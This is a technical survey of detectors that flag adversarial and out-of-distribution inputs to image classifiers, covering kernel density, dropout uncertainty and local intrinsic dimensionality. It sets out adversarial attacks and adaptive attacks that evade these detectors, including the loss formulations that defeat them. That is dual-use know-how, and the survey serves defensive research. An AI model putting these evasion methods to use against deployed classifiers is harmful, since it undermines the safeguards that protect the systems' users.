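# Detectors meant to flag both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

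## What a joint detector is and how its performance is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. It returns a label for every input, including inputs that fit none of the labels. Two kinds of input can make it give a wrong label with high confidence. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source that is not in the training data, such as a photo of a house number given to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles.

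A joint detector is a program added to a classifier to flag both adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, so that the system can refuse to answer or hand the image to a person. The detectors covered here, which researchers have been proposing since 2017, use values computed inside the classifier. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) derive one score from a network's intermediate layers and apply it to attacks, OOD inputs and the classifier's ordinary mistakes. They use a single score because the classifier's label is unreliable in all three cases.

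### Why high confidence is no safeguard

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presents the best-known adversarial example. The neural network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted the pixels by 0.007 on the network's scale, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image and is too small for a person to see. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

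*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a similar example for OOD inputs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes, gave a confidence of 0.99 to an image from SVHN, a set of house-number digits. It gave a confidence of 1.0 to a photograph from CIFAR-10 itself.

Most experiments define "out-of-distribution" by taking ordinary images from one dataset and abnormal ones from another. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes three related tasks. Novelty detection treats all the training data as one normal class, open-set recognition holds back some classes of a dataset and tests on them, and anomaly detection allows for abnormal items in the training data. Researchers often use the names interchangeably.

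The confidence figures in these examples come from the softmax, the last operation in the network. Before it, the network has one number per class, the logit z. The softmax turns the logits into class probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities always sum to one and depend only on the differences between logits. An input that resembles no class can therefore still get a high probability for the closest one. The exponential also magnifies small differences. With ten classes, if one logit exceeds the nine others by 5, its class gets a probability of 94%; if it exceeds them by 10, the probability is more than 99.9%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

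More training on the same images would not obviously help. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high confidence to inputs far from their training data. These networks are piecewise linear, so once an input is far enough from the data, moving it farther away changes the logits linearly and the gaps between them keep growing.

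### Features and the low-density assumption

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function. A layer's outputs for a given input are called the input's features at that layer. Early layers respond to local detail such as edges and textures, while later layers respond to content closer to the class labels. Many of the experiments use a 34-layer ResNet, which has 512 features at its penultimate layer, the last before the class scores.

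Treating the layer's features as coordinates makes each image a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The score, or logit, for class c is linear in the penultimate features. It equals w_c · f(x) + b_c, where f(x) is the feature vector and w_c and b_c are learned constants. Straight boundaries therefore divide the space among the classes, and confidence rises as a point moves away from them, even in regions with no training images. A detector that works in feature space instead measures how close the point is to the training images.

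All the detectors rely on the assumption that adversarial and OOD inputs both land in regions of feature space where training data are sparse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) stated this most directly in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They described both kinds of input as lying far from the training distribution, either "statistically or adversarially", and proposed measuring the probability density of each input's features.

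The assumption is easy to motivate for OOD inputs, since an image with different content should have different features. It is less clear for adversarial inputs. The altered panda image must have features outside the panda region, or the network would still classify it as a panda, but a density score will catch it only if those features are also outside the gibbon region. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in 2014 that classifiers fail at points with low probability in the data, but they meant the input images, not their features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) disputed that adversarial examples have any intrinsic property that sets them apart.

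### The common recipe

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, observed that most of these detectors are variants of one algorithm, and wrote it out in general form. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

1. Pass the input through the classifier, and record the predicted label and the features at each chosen layer.
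2. At each layer, compute a statistic that grows as the features depart from those of ordinary images. It may be a distance, a density or a count of neighbours.
3. Combine the layers' statistics into one score.
4. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

The detectors differ mainly in the second step. A statistic can compare the input with all ordinary images or only with those of the predicted class. The narrower comparison suits adversarial examples, because a panda image altered to be classified as a gibbon may look ordinary among images in general but unusual among gibbon images. The raw output of a modern network's layers can exceed a million numbers, which makes these comparisons difficult in practice. Lee and colleagues average each feature over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel. Capelli and colleagues instead compress the layer's output with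 a matrix decomposition.

Combining layers matters because no single layer is best for every abnormal input. According to *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), most OOD methods use the penultimate-layer features or the logits, although intermediate layers are often more informative. Lee and colleagues had found the same for several OOD datasets and one attack. They attributed this to lower layers keeping more information specific to the individual input.

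Many detectors combine the layers by logistic regression, which multiplies each layer's statistic by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the input is abnormal. Fitting the weights requires examples labeled "ordinary" and "abnormal", so the detector is supervised, and its designers must choose in advance which attacks or foreign datasets will represent the abnormal class. Lee and colleagues, for instance, set aside 10% of the test images, together with attacked and noisy versions of them, to fit the weights of their adversarial detector.

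A clean-data detector uses only ordinary inputs, so it needs another way to make the layers comparable, because a distance of 40 may be normal at one layer and extreme at the next. Raghuram and colleagues convert each statistic into a p-value, roughly the share of ordinary inputs with a value at least as extreme, and combine the p-values by a fixed rule. They argue that supervised detectors often fail on kinds of abnormal input that were not in their training examples.

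Neither type needs abnormal examples for the last step, setting the threshold. The designer picks a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 1%, runs the detector on a set of ordinary images, and sets the threshold so that the detector flags no more than 1% of them.

### Reading the numbers

The detection rate is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, a false positive rate of 5%, and report the detection rate at that threshold.

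Many papers call this figure "TNR at 95% TPR", which can mislead because papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Lee and colleagues count ordinary inputs as positive, so a true positive is an ordinary image the detector accepted and a true negative is an abnormal image it caught. Raghuram and colleagues do the opposite, so a false positive is an ordinary image flagged by mistake.

When attacks are rare, a detector with a low false positive rate and a high detection rate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a system receives 1,000 clean images and 10 attacked ones, and its detector has a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%. It raises 50 false alarms and catches 9 attacks, so only about 15% of its 59 alarms are real. If the same detector received 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, about 95% of its alarms would be real. Test sets often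 resemble the second case. For example, the "detection accuracy" that Lee and colleagues report is calculated as if half of all inputs were abnormal.

The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random abnormal input gets a more abnormal score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%, which some papers write as 0.5 and 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the AUROC is less suitable when one class is much rarer than the other, and added a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common each class is.

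The AUROC can overstate how well a detector would work in use, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would raise too many false alarms to be acceptable. Lee and colleagues tested softmax confidence as a detector, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as the OOD inputs. The AUROC was 89.9%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught only 32.5% of the house numbers.

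An AUROC well below 50% means that the ranking is reversed. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured softmax confidence on 14 network designs trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers was 89%. They then attacked ordinary images with projected gradient descent, which raises the probability of a wrong class step by step. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of the full range, the AUROC was 37%; at 4/255 it was 10.5%, and at 8/255 it was 2.3%. At 8/255, the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98 of 100 random pairs of one attacked and one ordinary image. Reversing the score would catch the attacked images but would rank house numbers as more ordinary than CIFAR-10 photographs, so softmax confidence alone cannot serve as a joint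 detector.

### The standard attacks

Attackers find their changes with the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to increase the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step and moves every pixel by the same amount ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

J is the training loss, which measures the classifier's error on image x with true label y. Such a small step can change the classifier's output substantially because its effects across pixel values add up. For a simple weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the total by ε · m · n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072, so even a change of 1/255 per value shifts the total by about 12 times the average magnitude of the weights. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues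 argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same effect.

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step many times at a smaller size and keeps the total change within ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, usually with a random starting point close to the image. DeepFool treats the class boundaries around the image as flat, looks for the nearest one, and steps just across it.

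The Carlini-Wagner attack is slower and generally stronger. It searches for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, Z denotes the logits and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants. This term shrinks as the logit of t rises relative to the largest other logit. The constant c, which the attack finds by repeated trial, weights the two terms against each other. The confidence setting, κ, determines how far t must lead. At κ = 0, the second term stops shrinking once t is barely ahead, so the result sits just past the boundary. At κ = 10, it keeps shrinking until t leads by 10, and the softmax then rates t about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. This produces a high-confidence adversarial example but requires a somewhat larger change to the image. The setting matters for detection because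 a detector may have learned only to flag images close to a boundary.

The attacks are far from equal. Lee and colleagues ran four of them on the CIFAR-10 ResNet:

| Attack | Average largest pixel change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.67% |
| FGSM | 0.25 | 23.98% |
| BIM | 0.26 | 0.02% |
| DeepFool | 0.36 | 0.33% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.08 | 0.00% |

FGSM made large changes to the images, but the classifier still labeled almost a quarter of them correctly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, notes that FGSM's designers built it for speed and not to find the smallest change. Papers abbreviate the Carlini-Wagner attack as "CW" or "C&W", and the 2018 paper on local intrinsic dimensionality calls it "Opt".

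### What the attacker knows

An attack can be easy or hard to detect, depending on whether the attacker accounts for the detector. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. In the strongest adaptive attack, the attacker knows every parameter of both. A limited-knowledge attacker falls between these extremes, knowing how the defender built the detector but having no access to the trained detector itself. Carlini and Wagner call the oblivious attacker "zero-knowledge" and the fully informed attacker "perfect-knowledge".

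Carlini and Wagner tested a detector from Metzen and colleagues, a second network that reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of adversarial examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Against an oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% but also flagged 28% of ordinary images. The perfect-knowledge attack defeated the detector completely. The average change to the image had to grow by 34% but remained invisible to a person.

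In the limited-knowledge test, the training data was split in half and a detector was trained on each half. Adversarial examples made to fool the first detector were then tried on the second. On handwritten digits, 84% of them also fooled the second detector, and 98% did when the attacker used high-confidence examples. This test is informative only for a detector that resists the oblivious attack but fails against the fully informed one. If the oblivious attack succeeds, the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, and if the fully informed attack fails, a less informed one will fail too.

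An adaptive attack usually adds a term to the attacker's loss so that minimising the loss also lowers the detector's score. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious term often makes a detector look much more robust than it is. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weaker evidence for a detector than a successful one is against it.

The results of adaptive attacks also need two figures: how often the attack changes the label and how often the detector catches it. Kalita and Singh attacked a detector that checks whether the label survives mild changes such as blur or a small rotation. With a pixel budget of 4/255, an oblivious PGD attack changed the label in 98% of cases, and the detector's AUROC was 81%. When they gave evasion a heavy weight, the AUROC fell to 9%, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the label, so the AUROC alone would overstate the attack's success. At a lighter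 weight, 70% of the attacks changed the label and the AUROC was 67%, a much more serious result for a defender. They did not try stronger adaptive attacks.

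## Kernel density and dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues, 2017)

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman and colleagues (2017) proposed a detector that uses logistic regression to combine two scores for each image. The first is the density of training images around the image in feature space. The second is how much the classifier's output varies when dropout randomly disables parts of the network. They built the detector for adversarial inputs and did not test it on out-of-distribution inputs, but researchers working on joint detection later used it as a baseline.

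The design starts from the idea that natural images lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Each class has its own part of that surface. An adversarial change alters the label without altering what the picture shows, so Feinman and colleagues assumed that it pushes the image off the surface. The image could then end up in one of three places:

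- Far from the images of the wrong class. Its density under that class should then be low.
- Close to those images and also close to the decision boundary. The density may look normal here, but the classifier's output should be unstable, which is why the detector has a second score.
- Close to those images but far from the boundary. Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that such an image would be very difficult to detect.

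### Kernel density

Suppose the classifier assigns image x to class t. The detector takes the penultimate-layer features φ(x) and compares them with the features of the training images x_i of class t:

K(x) = Σ_i exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

Each training image adds a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks quickly with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001, so nearly all of the density comes from the closest images. An input with a low total is suspicious. Without the minus sign in the exponent, distant images would count for more than near ones. Carlini and Wagner omit it from their formula, evidently by mistake, since they too treat low values as adversarial.

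The bandwidth σ sets how far each training image's influence reaches. Too small a value leaves gaps in the density between neighbouring training images, and too large a value makes the density almost the same everywhere. The right value depends heavily on the data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tuned σ on three datasets and chose 3.79 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

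As a check, Feinman and colleagues tracked a few MNIST images through the steps of a BIM attack. The density under the original class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. The researchers expected the image to move towards the wrong class without reaching it. However, the attack raised the score the detector relies on, even though it was not designed to.

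### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout is a training technique in which the network sets a random share of its units to zero at each step, so that it cannot depend on any single one. Normally dropout is off once training ends. The detector leaves it on and runs the same image through the network 50 times, with a different random set of units missing each time. The result is 50 lists of class probabilities, p_1 to p_50, with average p̄. The uncertainty is

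U(x) = (1/50) Σ_i ‖p_i‖² − ‖p̄‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. U equals the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes. If all 50 runs agree exactly, U is 0. If half the runs give class A a probability of 100% and the other half give class B 100%, U is 0.5.

The justification comes from Bayesian statistics, which works with a range of plausible network weights instead of one fixed set. Gal and Ghahramani had shown that running a network with dropout approximates drawing weights from that range. The sampled weights should give similar predictions where the training data determine the answer well, and different predictions elsewhere. Dropout can therefore distinguish between two inputs that are equally far from their nearest training examples but differ in how well the data determine the prediction.

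Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, worked out what the variance measures. The standard Bayesian quantity is the mutual information, which is how much one would learn about the weights from being told the input's true label:

I = H(p̄) − (1/50) Σ_i H(p_i)

H is the entropy, −Σ_j p_j log p_j, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. Replacing log p with p − 1, the first term of its series expansion, turns I into U. The variance U is therefore a rough approximation of the mutual information I, and both are low when the runs agree, even if each run spreads its probability over several classes. For example, a badly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 may get about 50% for each class in every run. Its entropy is high, but U stays low because the runs agree, so the detector does not flag the image.

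Smith and Gal also pointed out that the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so a confident prediction forces it to be low. A confident prediction also forces U to be low, because no ‖p_i‖² can exceed 1 and U is therefore at most 1 − ‖p̄‖². For example, an image whose average probability for some class is 99% has a U below 0.02, whether or not that class is correct. Attacks raise the probability of a wrong class, so a strong enough attack will lower the uncertainty as a side effect.

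### Fitting and testing the detector

Feinman and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with accuracies of 98.7%, 82.6% and 92.2%. They then attacked the test images that the networks had classified correctly, using a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes few pixels, FGSM, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the most influential pixels by a large amount each. They also ran two versions of BIM. One stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary.

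To fit the logistic regression, Feinman and colleagues attacked the training images in the same ways, computed both scores for the original and attacked images, and rescaled the scores to a common range. They described the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. This is true of the two scores, but the weights that combine them depend on the attacks used for fitting. The combined detector is supervised, and it was tested on the same attacks used to fit it.

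The test set also contained a noisy counterpart for each adversarial image, with a random change of the same size, and these noisy images counted as normal. Ma and colleagues explain that a network should tolerate random noise, so flagging a noisy image would be a false alarm. The noisy images also help test whether a score responds specifically to adversarial changes or to any change at all. On CIFAR-10, 83% of the images from the early-stopping BIM attack had higher uncertainty than their noisy counterparts, and 77% had lower density.

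Other experiments found less of a difference between adversarial and noisy images. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) reports that uncertainty looked very similar on adversarial images and on images with Gaussian noise. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) found that density could not separate noisy images from JSMA or high-confidence Carlini-Wagner adversarial images on a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network.

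The AUROC of the combined detector, with normal and noisy images together as the ordinary class, was as follows:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.6% | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 97.2% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| BIM, continued past it | 82.1% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| JSMA | 98.1% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.9% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| All attacks together | 92.6% | 85.5% | 90.2% |

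The two BIM attacks show how the scores complement each other. On CIFAR-10, the early-stopping version raised the uncertainty of 83% of images and lowered the density of 76%. The longer version lowered the density of 99% but raised the uncertainty of only 4%. Ma and colleagues suggest that images from the longer version lie so far past the decision boundary that the network gives the same wrong answer even with half of its units missing. A logistic regression fitted on such images can learn to treat low uncertainty as a sign of an attack, but one fitted on FGSM images almost always scored them as less likely to be adversarial than clean images.

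Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own networks and found that combining the scores often added little. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, density and dropout uncertainty each had an AUROC of 91.4% alone, and together they had 93.8%. Against FGSM, density had 64.9%, dropout uncertainty had 70.5%, and the two together had 70.4%.

In their work on joint detection, Lee and colleagues used a modified version of the method as a baseline, but only for adversarial inputs. It combined kernel density with the classifier's highest softmax probability instead of dropout uncertainty. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC was between 81% and 82.3% for FGSM, BIM and DeepFool but only 55.9% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. For OOD inputs, they compared their detector with methods based on softmax confidence, so their main comparison does not show how well kernel density would have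 detected those inputs.

### Attacks on the density score

Carlini and Wagner tested density and dropout uncertainty as two separate detectors. An oblivious attack was enough to defeat the density detector on CIFAR-10. They compared each test image with the closest adversarial example they could find, and the adversarial image had the higher density in 80% of cases. A detector that flags low densities would therefore tend to accept the adversarial image before the original.

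Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with 92% of their Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 having a lower density than the originals. But they used a version of the attack that concentrated the change in a few pixels, and the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images was 2.70. The version that Carlini and Wagner used spreads the change over the whole image and needed a distance of only about 0.2 on their CIFAR-10 network. The networks also differed, and the bandwidths may have too. Pang and colleagues, who also used the spread-out version, got an AUROC of 95.3% for density on another ResNet, but this fell to 75.4% when they set the attack's confidence to 10. The 80% figure therefore doesn't hold for CIFAR-10 classifiers in general, but it shows that an attack can raise the density without being designed to.

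On MNIST density did detect the oblivious attack, so Carlini and Wagner designed an adaptive one. They added a second penalty to their usual objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(−log K(x′) − ε, 0))

The term ℓ is the usual loss that pushes the image into the wrong class. The new term is positive while the density of x′ is too low and zero once it is high enough. They set ε to the median of −log K over the training images, so the penalty disappears only when the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. This is a demanding target, since a detector with a 5% false positive rate flags only the lowest densities. The logarithm helps the search because K is almost zero and almost flat far from the training images, whereas −log K behaves roughly like the squared distance to the nearest training image and still indicates which way to move.

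The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the penalty vanished. It succeeded on MNIST, but the average distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a distance at which people begin to notice the change. To save time, the attack used a density estimate from a random sample of 100 training images. This suggested that an attacker would not need the defender's data, which a further test confirmed. The defender used 95% of the training images, and the attacker built a separate density estimate from the other 5%. The attack worked just as well, at the same average distance.

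Carlini and Wagner think kernel density works better on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and earlier work had found a very similar classifier effective on that dataset.

### Attacks on dropout uncertainty

Dropout uncertainty was harder to defeat. With 30 runs per image and a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, it caught 96% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and JSMA and flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack that did not account for the detector, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

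In their first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class. Its logit was the largest ordinary logit multiplied by 1 + U(x) − 0.02, so it exceeded all the others whenever the uncertainty passed the threshold. They then ran their standard attack on this eleven-class network. The same approach had worked against other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the adversarial examples it produced.

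The reason was the scale of the new term. A single constant c works only if the terms it multiplies stay within a similar range throughout the search. Logits do, but U depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude. With two classes, for example, halving the logit gap from 10 to 5 raises the weaker class's probability from about 0.00005 to about 0.007, a factor of almost 150. No single value of c suited the whole search, so gradient descent rarely found a successful image.

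The second attack left U out of the objective altogether. Carlini and Wagner drew a number of random dropout settings and froze each one, which gave them a set of ordinary, deterministic networks. They then added up the usual Carlini-Wagner loss over all of these networks, calculated from the logits:

ℓ′(x′) = Σ_j ℓ_j(x′)

Minimising this sum pushes every network in the set towards the same wrong class. If the set is large enough, networks with new dropout settings will usually agree too, which keeps the uncertainty low. This exploits a limitation that Smith and Gal later described. Once the average probability of the wrong class reaches 99%, U cannot exceed the threshold of 0.02.

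The attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still could not see the change. The same method worked without access to the defender's network. On MNIST, 90% of examples made for one network fooled another trained on different data, and increasing the distance by a further 15% raised this to 98%.

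Carlini and Wagner nevertheless considered dropout the most effective of the ten defences they examined, and the only one they had not completely broken. An attacker who knows the network but not the random settings has to find an image that fools many networks at once, which is almost as hard as attacking an unseen network. They called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

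*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) later tested dropout and three other ways of estimating Bayesian uncertainty on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Detection failed even against PGD attacks aimed only at changing the label. This does not necessarily conflict with the 95% that Carlini and Wagner had measured on CIFAR-10. PGD keeps increasing the classifier's error after the label has changed, much like the longer BIM attack, whereas a low-confidence Carlini-Wagner example stops just past the boundary, where dropout runs are most likely to disagree. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method for Bayesian networks, was among the other methods tested and also failed, so dropout's crude approximation does not fully explain the weakness.

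Feng and colleagues also examined the code behind several earlier claims that Bayesian networks resist attack, including the code for Smith and Gal's detection experiments. They attributed the favourable results to implementation errors and could not reproduce those results after correcting the code. Smith and Gal's mathematical argument about variance does not depend on those experiments.

In their third test, networks had to detect out-of-distribution inputs by their uncertainty, telling MNIST from FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Simple attacks made the networks reject mainly in-distribution images. An attacker can therefore also manipulate an uncertainty score to make a system refuse inputs it should accept.

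### Training the classifier to protect the density score

Pang and colleagues kept the density detector and changed how the classifier learns. Standard training raises the probability of the correct class and pays no attention to how the remainder is divided among the others. Pang and colleagues wanted the remainder divided equally. Their loss, called reverse cross-entropy, is

L(x, y) = −(1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠y} log p_j(x)

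where y is the correct class and C is the number of classes. Minimising it teaches the network to do the reverse of classification, giving the correct class the lowest probability and the other classes equal ones. After training, they reverse the sign of every logit. The correct class then has the highest probability, and the others remain equal.

With ten classes, an ordinary image should now have nine equal logits. Logits are linear in the penultimate features, so the features must nearly satisfy eight linear equations. The images of each class therefore gather in a thin region of feature space. To pass the detector, an adversarial image must now reach the wrong class's thin region, whereas before it could land almost anywhere on that class's side of the boundary.

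The change barely affected accuracy. A 32-layer ResNet had an error rate of 7.02% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.13% under standard training. Against oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10, kernel density improved most on the attacks it had detected least well. Its AUROC rose from 75.4% to 91.8% for the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack and from 85.8% to 95.4% for JSMA, but fell slightly for FGSM, from 99.7% to 98.0%.

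Pang and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack on kernel density. Wan, Chen and colleagues later repeated the comparison in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020). In the table, distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack fails if the image's density stays below the training median.

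| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, reverse | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion (Pang and colleagues) | 17.12 | 31.59 | 1.26 | 3.89 |
| Attacks that failed (Pang and colleagues) | 1% | 77% | 0% | 12% |
| Attacks that succeeded (Wan and colleagues) | 98.8% | 86.9% | 100% | 88.0% |
| AUROC (Wan and colleagues) | 55.6% | 67.9% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

With the new loss, the attacker needed about three times the distortion on CIFAR-10 but still succeeded in 88% of cases. A practical detector would do no better than this 12% failure rate, because its threshold would be well below the median density. Pang and colleagues argued that the noise had become visible enough for a person to filter out the images, though the CIFAR-10 distortion of 3.89 is only about 1.5% of the pixel range. On MNIST, the attack failed 77% of the time in Pang and colleagues' experiment and about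 13% of the time in Wan and colleagues', although both report the same average distortion of 31.59.

One of Pang and colleagues' results favours pairing density with a second check. The adaptive attack produced images that passed the density test but received low confidence from the classifier. When they required a logit lead of 5, no image passed the density test, even on the conventionally trained networks. However, this is only one failed attack, and Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout also failed, in their case because of how they had written the objective.

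Wan and colleagues also had trouble getting the reverse loss to converge on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They suggested that requiring equal probabilities for all the wrong classes was too strict. Their own loss instead trains the features of each class to follow a Gaussian distribution. It raised the density detector's AUROC under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 to 84.3%, but the attack still succeeded 70.1% of the time.

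## Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues, 2018)

Kernel density depends on how many training images lie near an input and how close they are. Ma and colleagues proposed instead measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. They used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data around a point occupy. They expected LID to be higher for adversarial images than for ordinary ones and built a detector to test this.

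Ma and colleagues illustrated how LID differs from density with two points, one normal and one adversarial. Both had 50 neighbours nearby, the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92), so these density measures could not separate them. The estimated LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

### From volume growth to a formula

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In m dimensions, volume grows with the m-th power of the radius, so two volumes are enough to find the dimension:

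V₂/V₁ = (r₂/r₁)^m, and therefore m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

For the ball this gives ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

For a dataset, the number of points within a given distance takes the place of volume. Suppose the images lie on a flat sheet inside a space with thousands of dimensions. Doubling the radius around one image then multiplies the number of images within it by about four, so the formula gives 2, the dimension of the sheet.

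Let F(r) be the share of images within distance r of the input x. Putting F in place of V, and comparing r with a very slightly larger radius, gives the definition:

LID_F(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

The LID at x is the limit of this value as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) = c · r^m, then F′(r) = c · m · r^(m−1) and the formula gives m. Real data are less regular, so the LID is usually not a whole number.

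Since F is unknown in practice, the detector has to estimate the LID from the distances to the k nearest neighbours, r_1 up to r_k. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues derived several estimators in 2015, and Ma and colleagues chose the maximum-likelihood one. It assumes that F(r) is proportional to r^m out to the k-th neighbour, an assumption that extreme value theory supports for the smallest distances in a sample. A neighbour then lies within distance r with probability (r/r_k)^m. The value of m that makes the observed distances most probable is

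LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

With k = 4 and distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, so the LID is about 1.7. With distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0, the average is −0.08 and the LID is about 12.5. In the second case, the point has no close neighbours but several at almost the same distance, which is typical of a space with many dimensions.

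The estimate depends only on the ratios between the distances. Distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 1.7, just as 1, 2, 3 and 4 do, although a kernel density with a fixed bandwidth would be far lower for the larger distances.

### Why adversarial images should have higher values

Like Feinman and colleagues, Ma and colleagues assumed that ordinary images lie on a surface with few dimensions. The LID of an ordinary image should then be roughly the dimension of that surface. An attacker can change every pixel independently, so the altered image probably ends up slightly off the surface, in a region with many more dimensions.

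Moving an image off the surface raises its estimated LID. If the image with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a flat surface moves 4 units straight off it, the distances become 4.12, 4.47, 5.00 and 5.66 by Pythagoras' theorem, and the LID rises from 1.7 to 5.9. A move of 0.5 units raises it only to 1.8. The image therefore has to move about as far as the gaps between neighbouring images before the LID changes much.

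Adversarial changes are much smaller in pixel space than the distance between two different photographs. The Carlini-Wagner images that Ma and colleagues made from CIFAR-10 photographs were an average distance of 0.37 from the originals. If the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) rises at all, it should rise mainly in later layers, where the small change in the pixels has grown into a large change in the features.

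Ma and colleagues gave another reason to expect high estimates for adversarial images. If nearly all of an adversarial image's neighbours came from its original class, the image would probably not be adversarial. Its neighbours should therefore come from more than one class and together span more dimensions than images of any single class.

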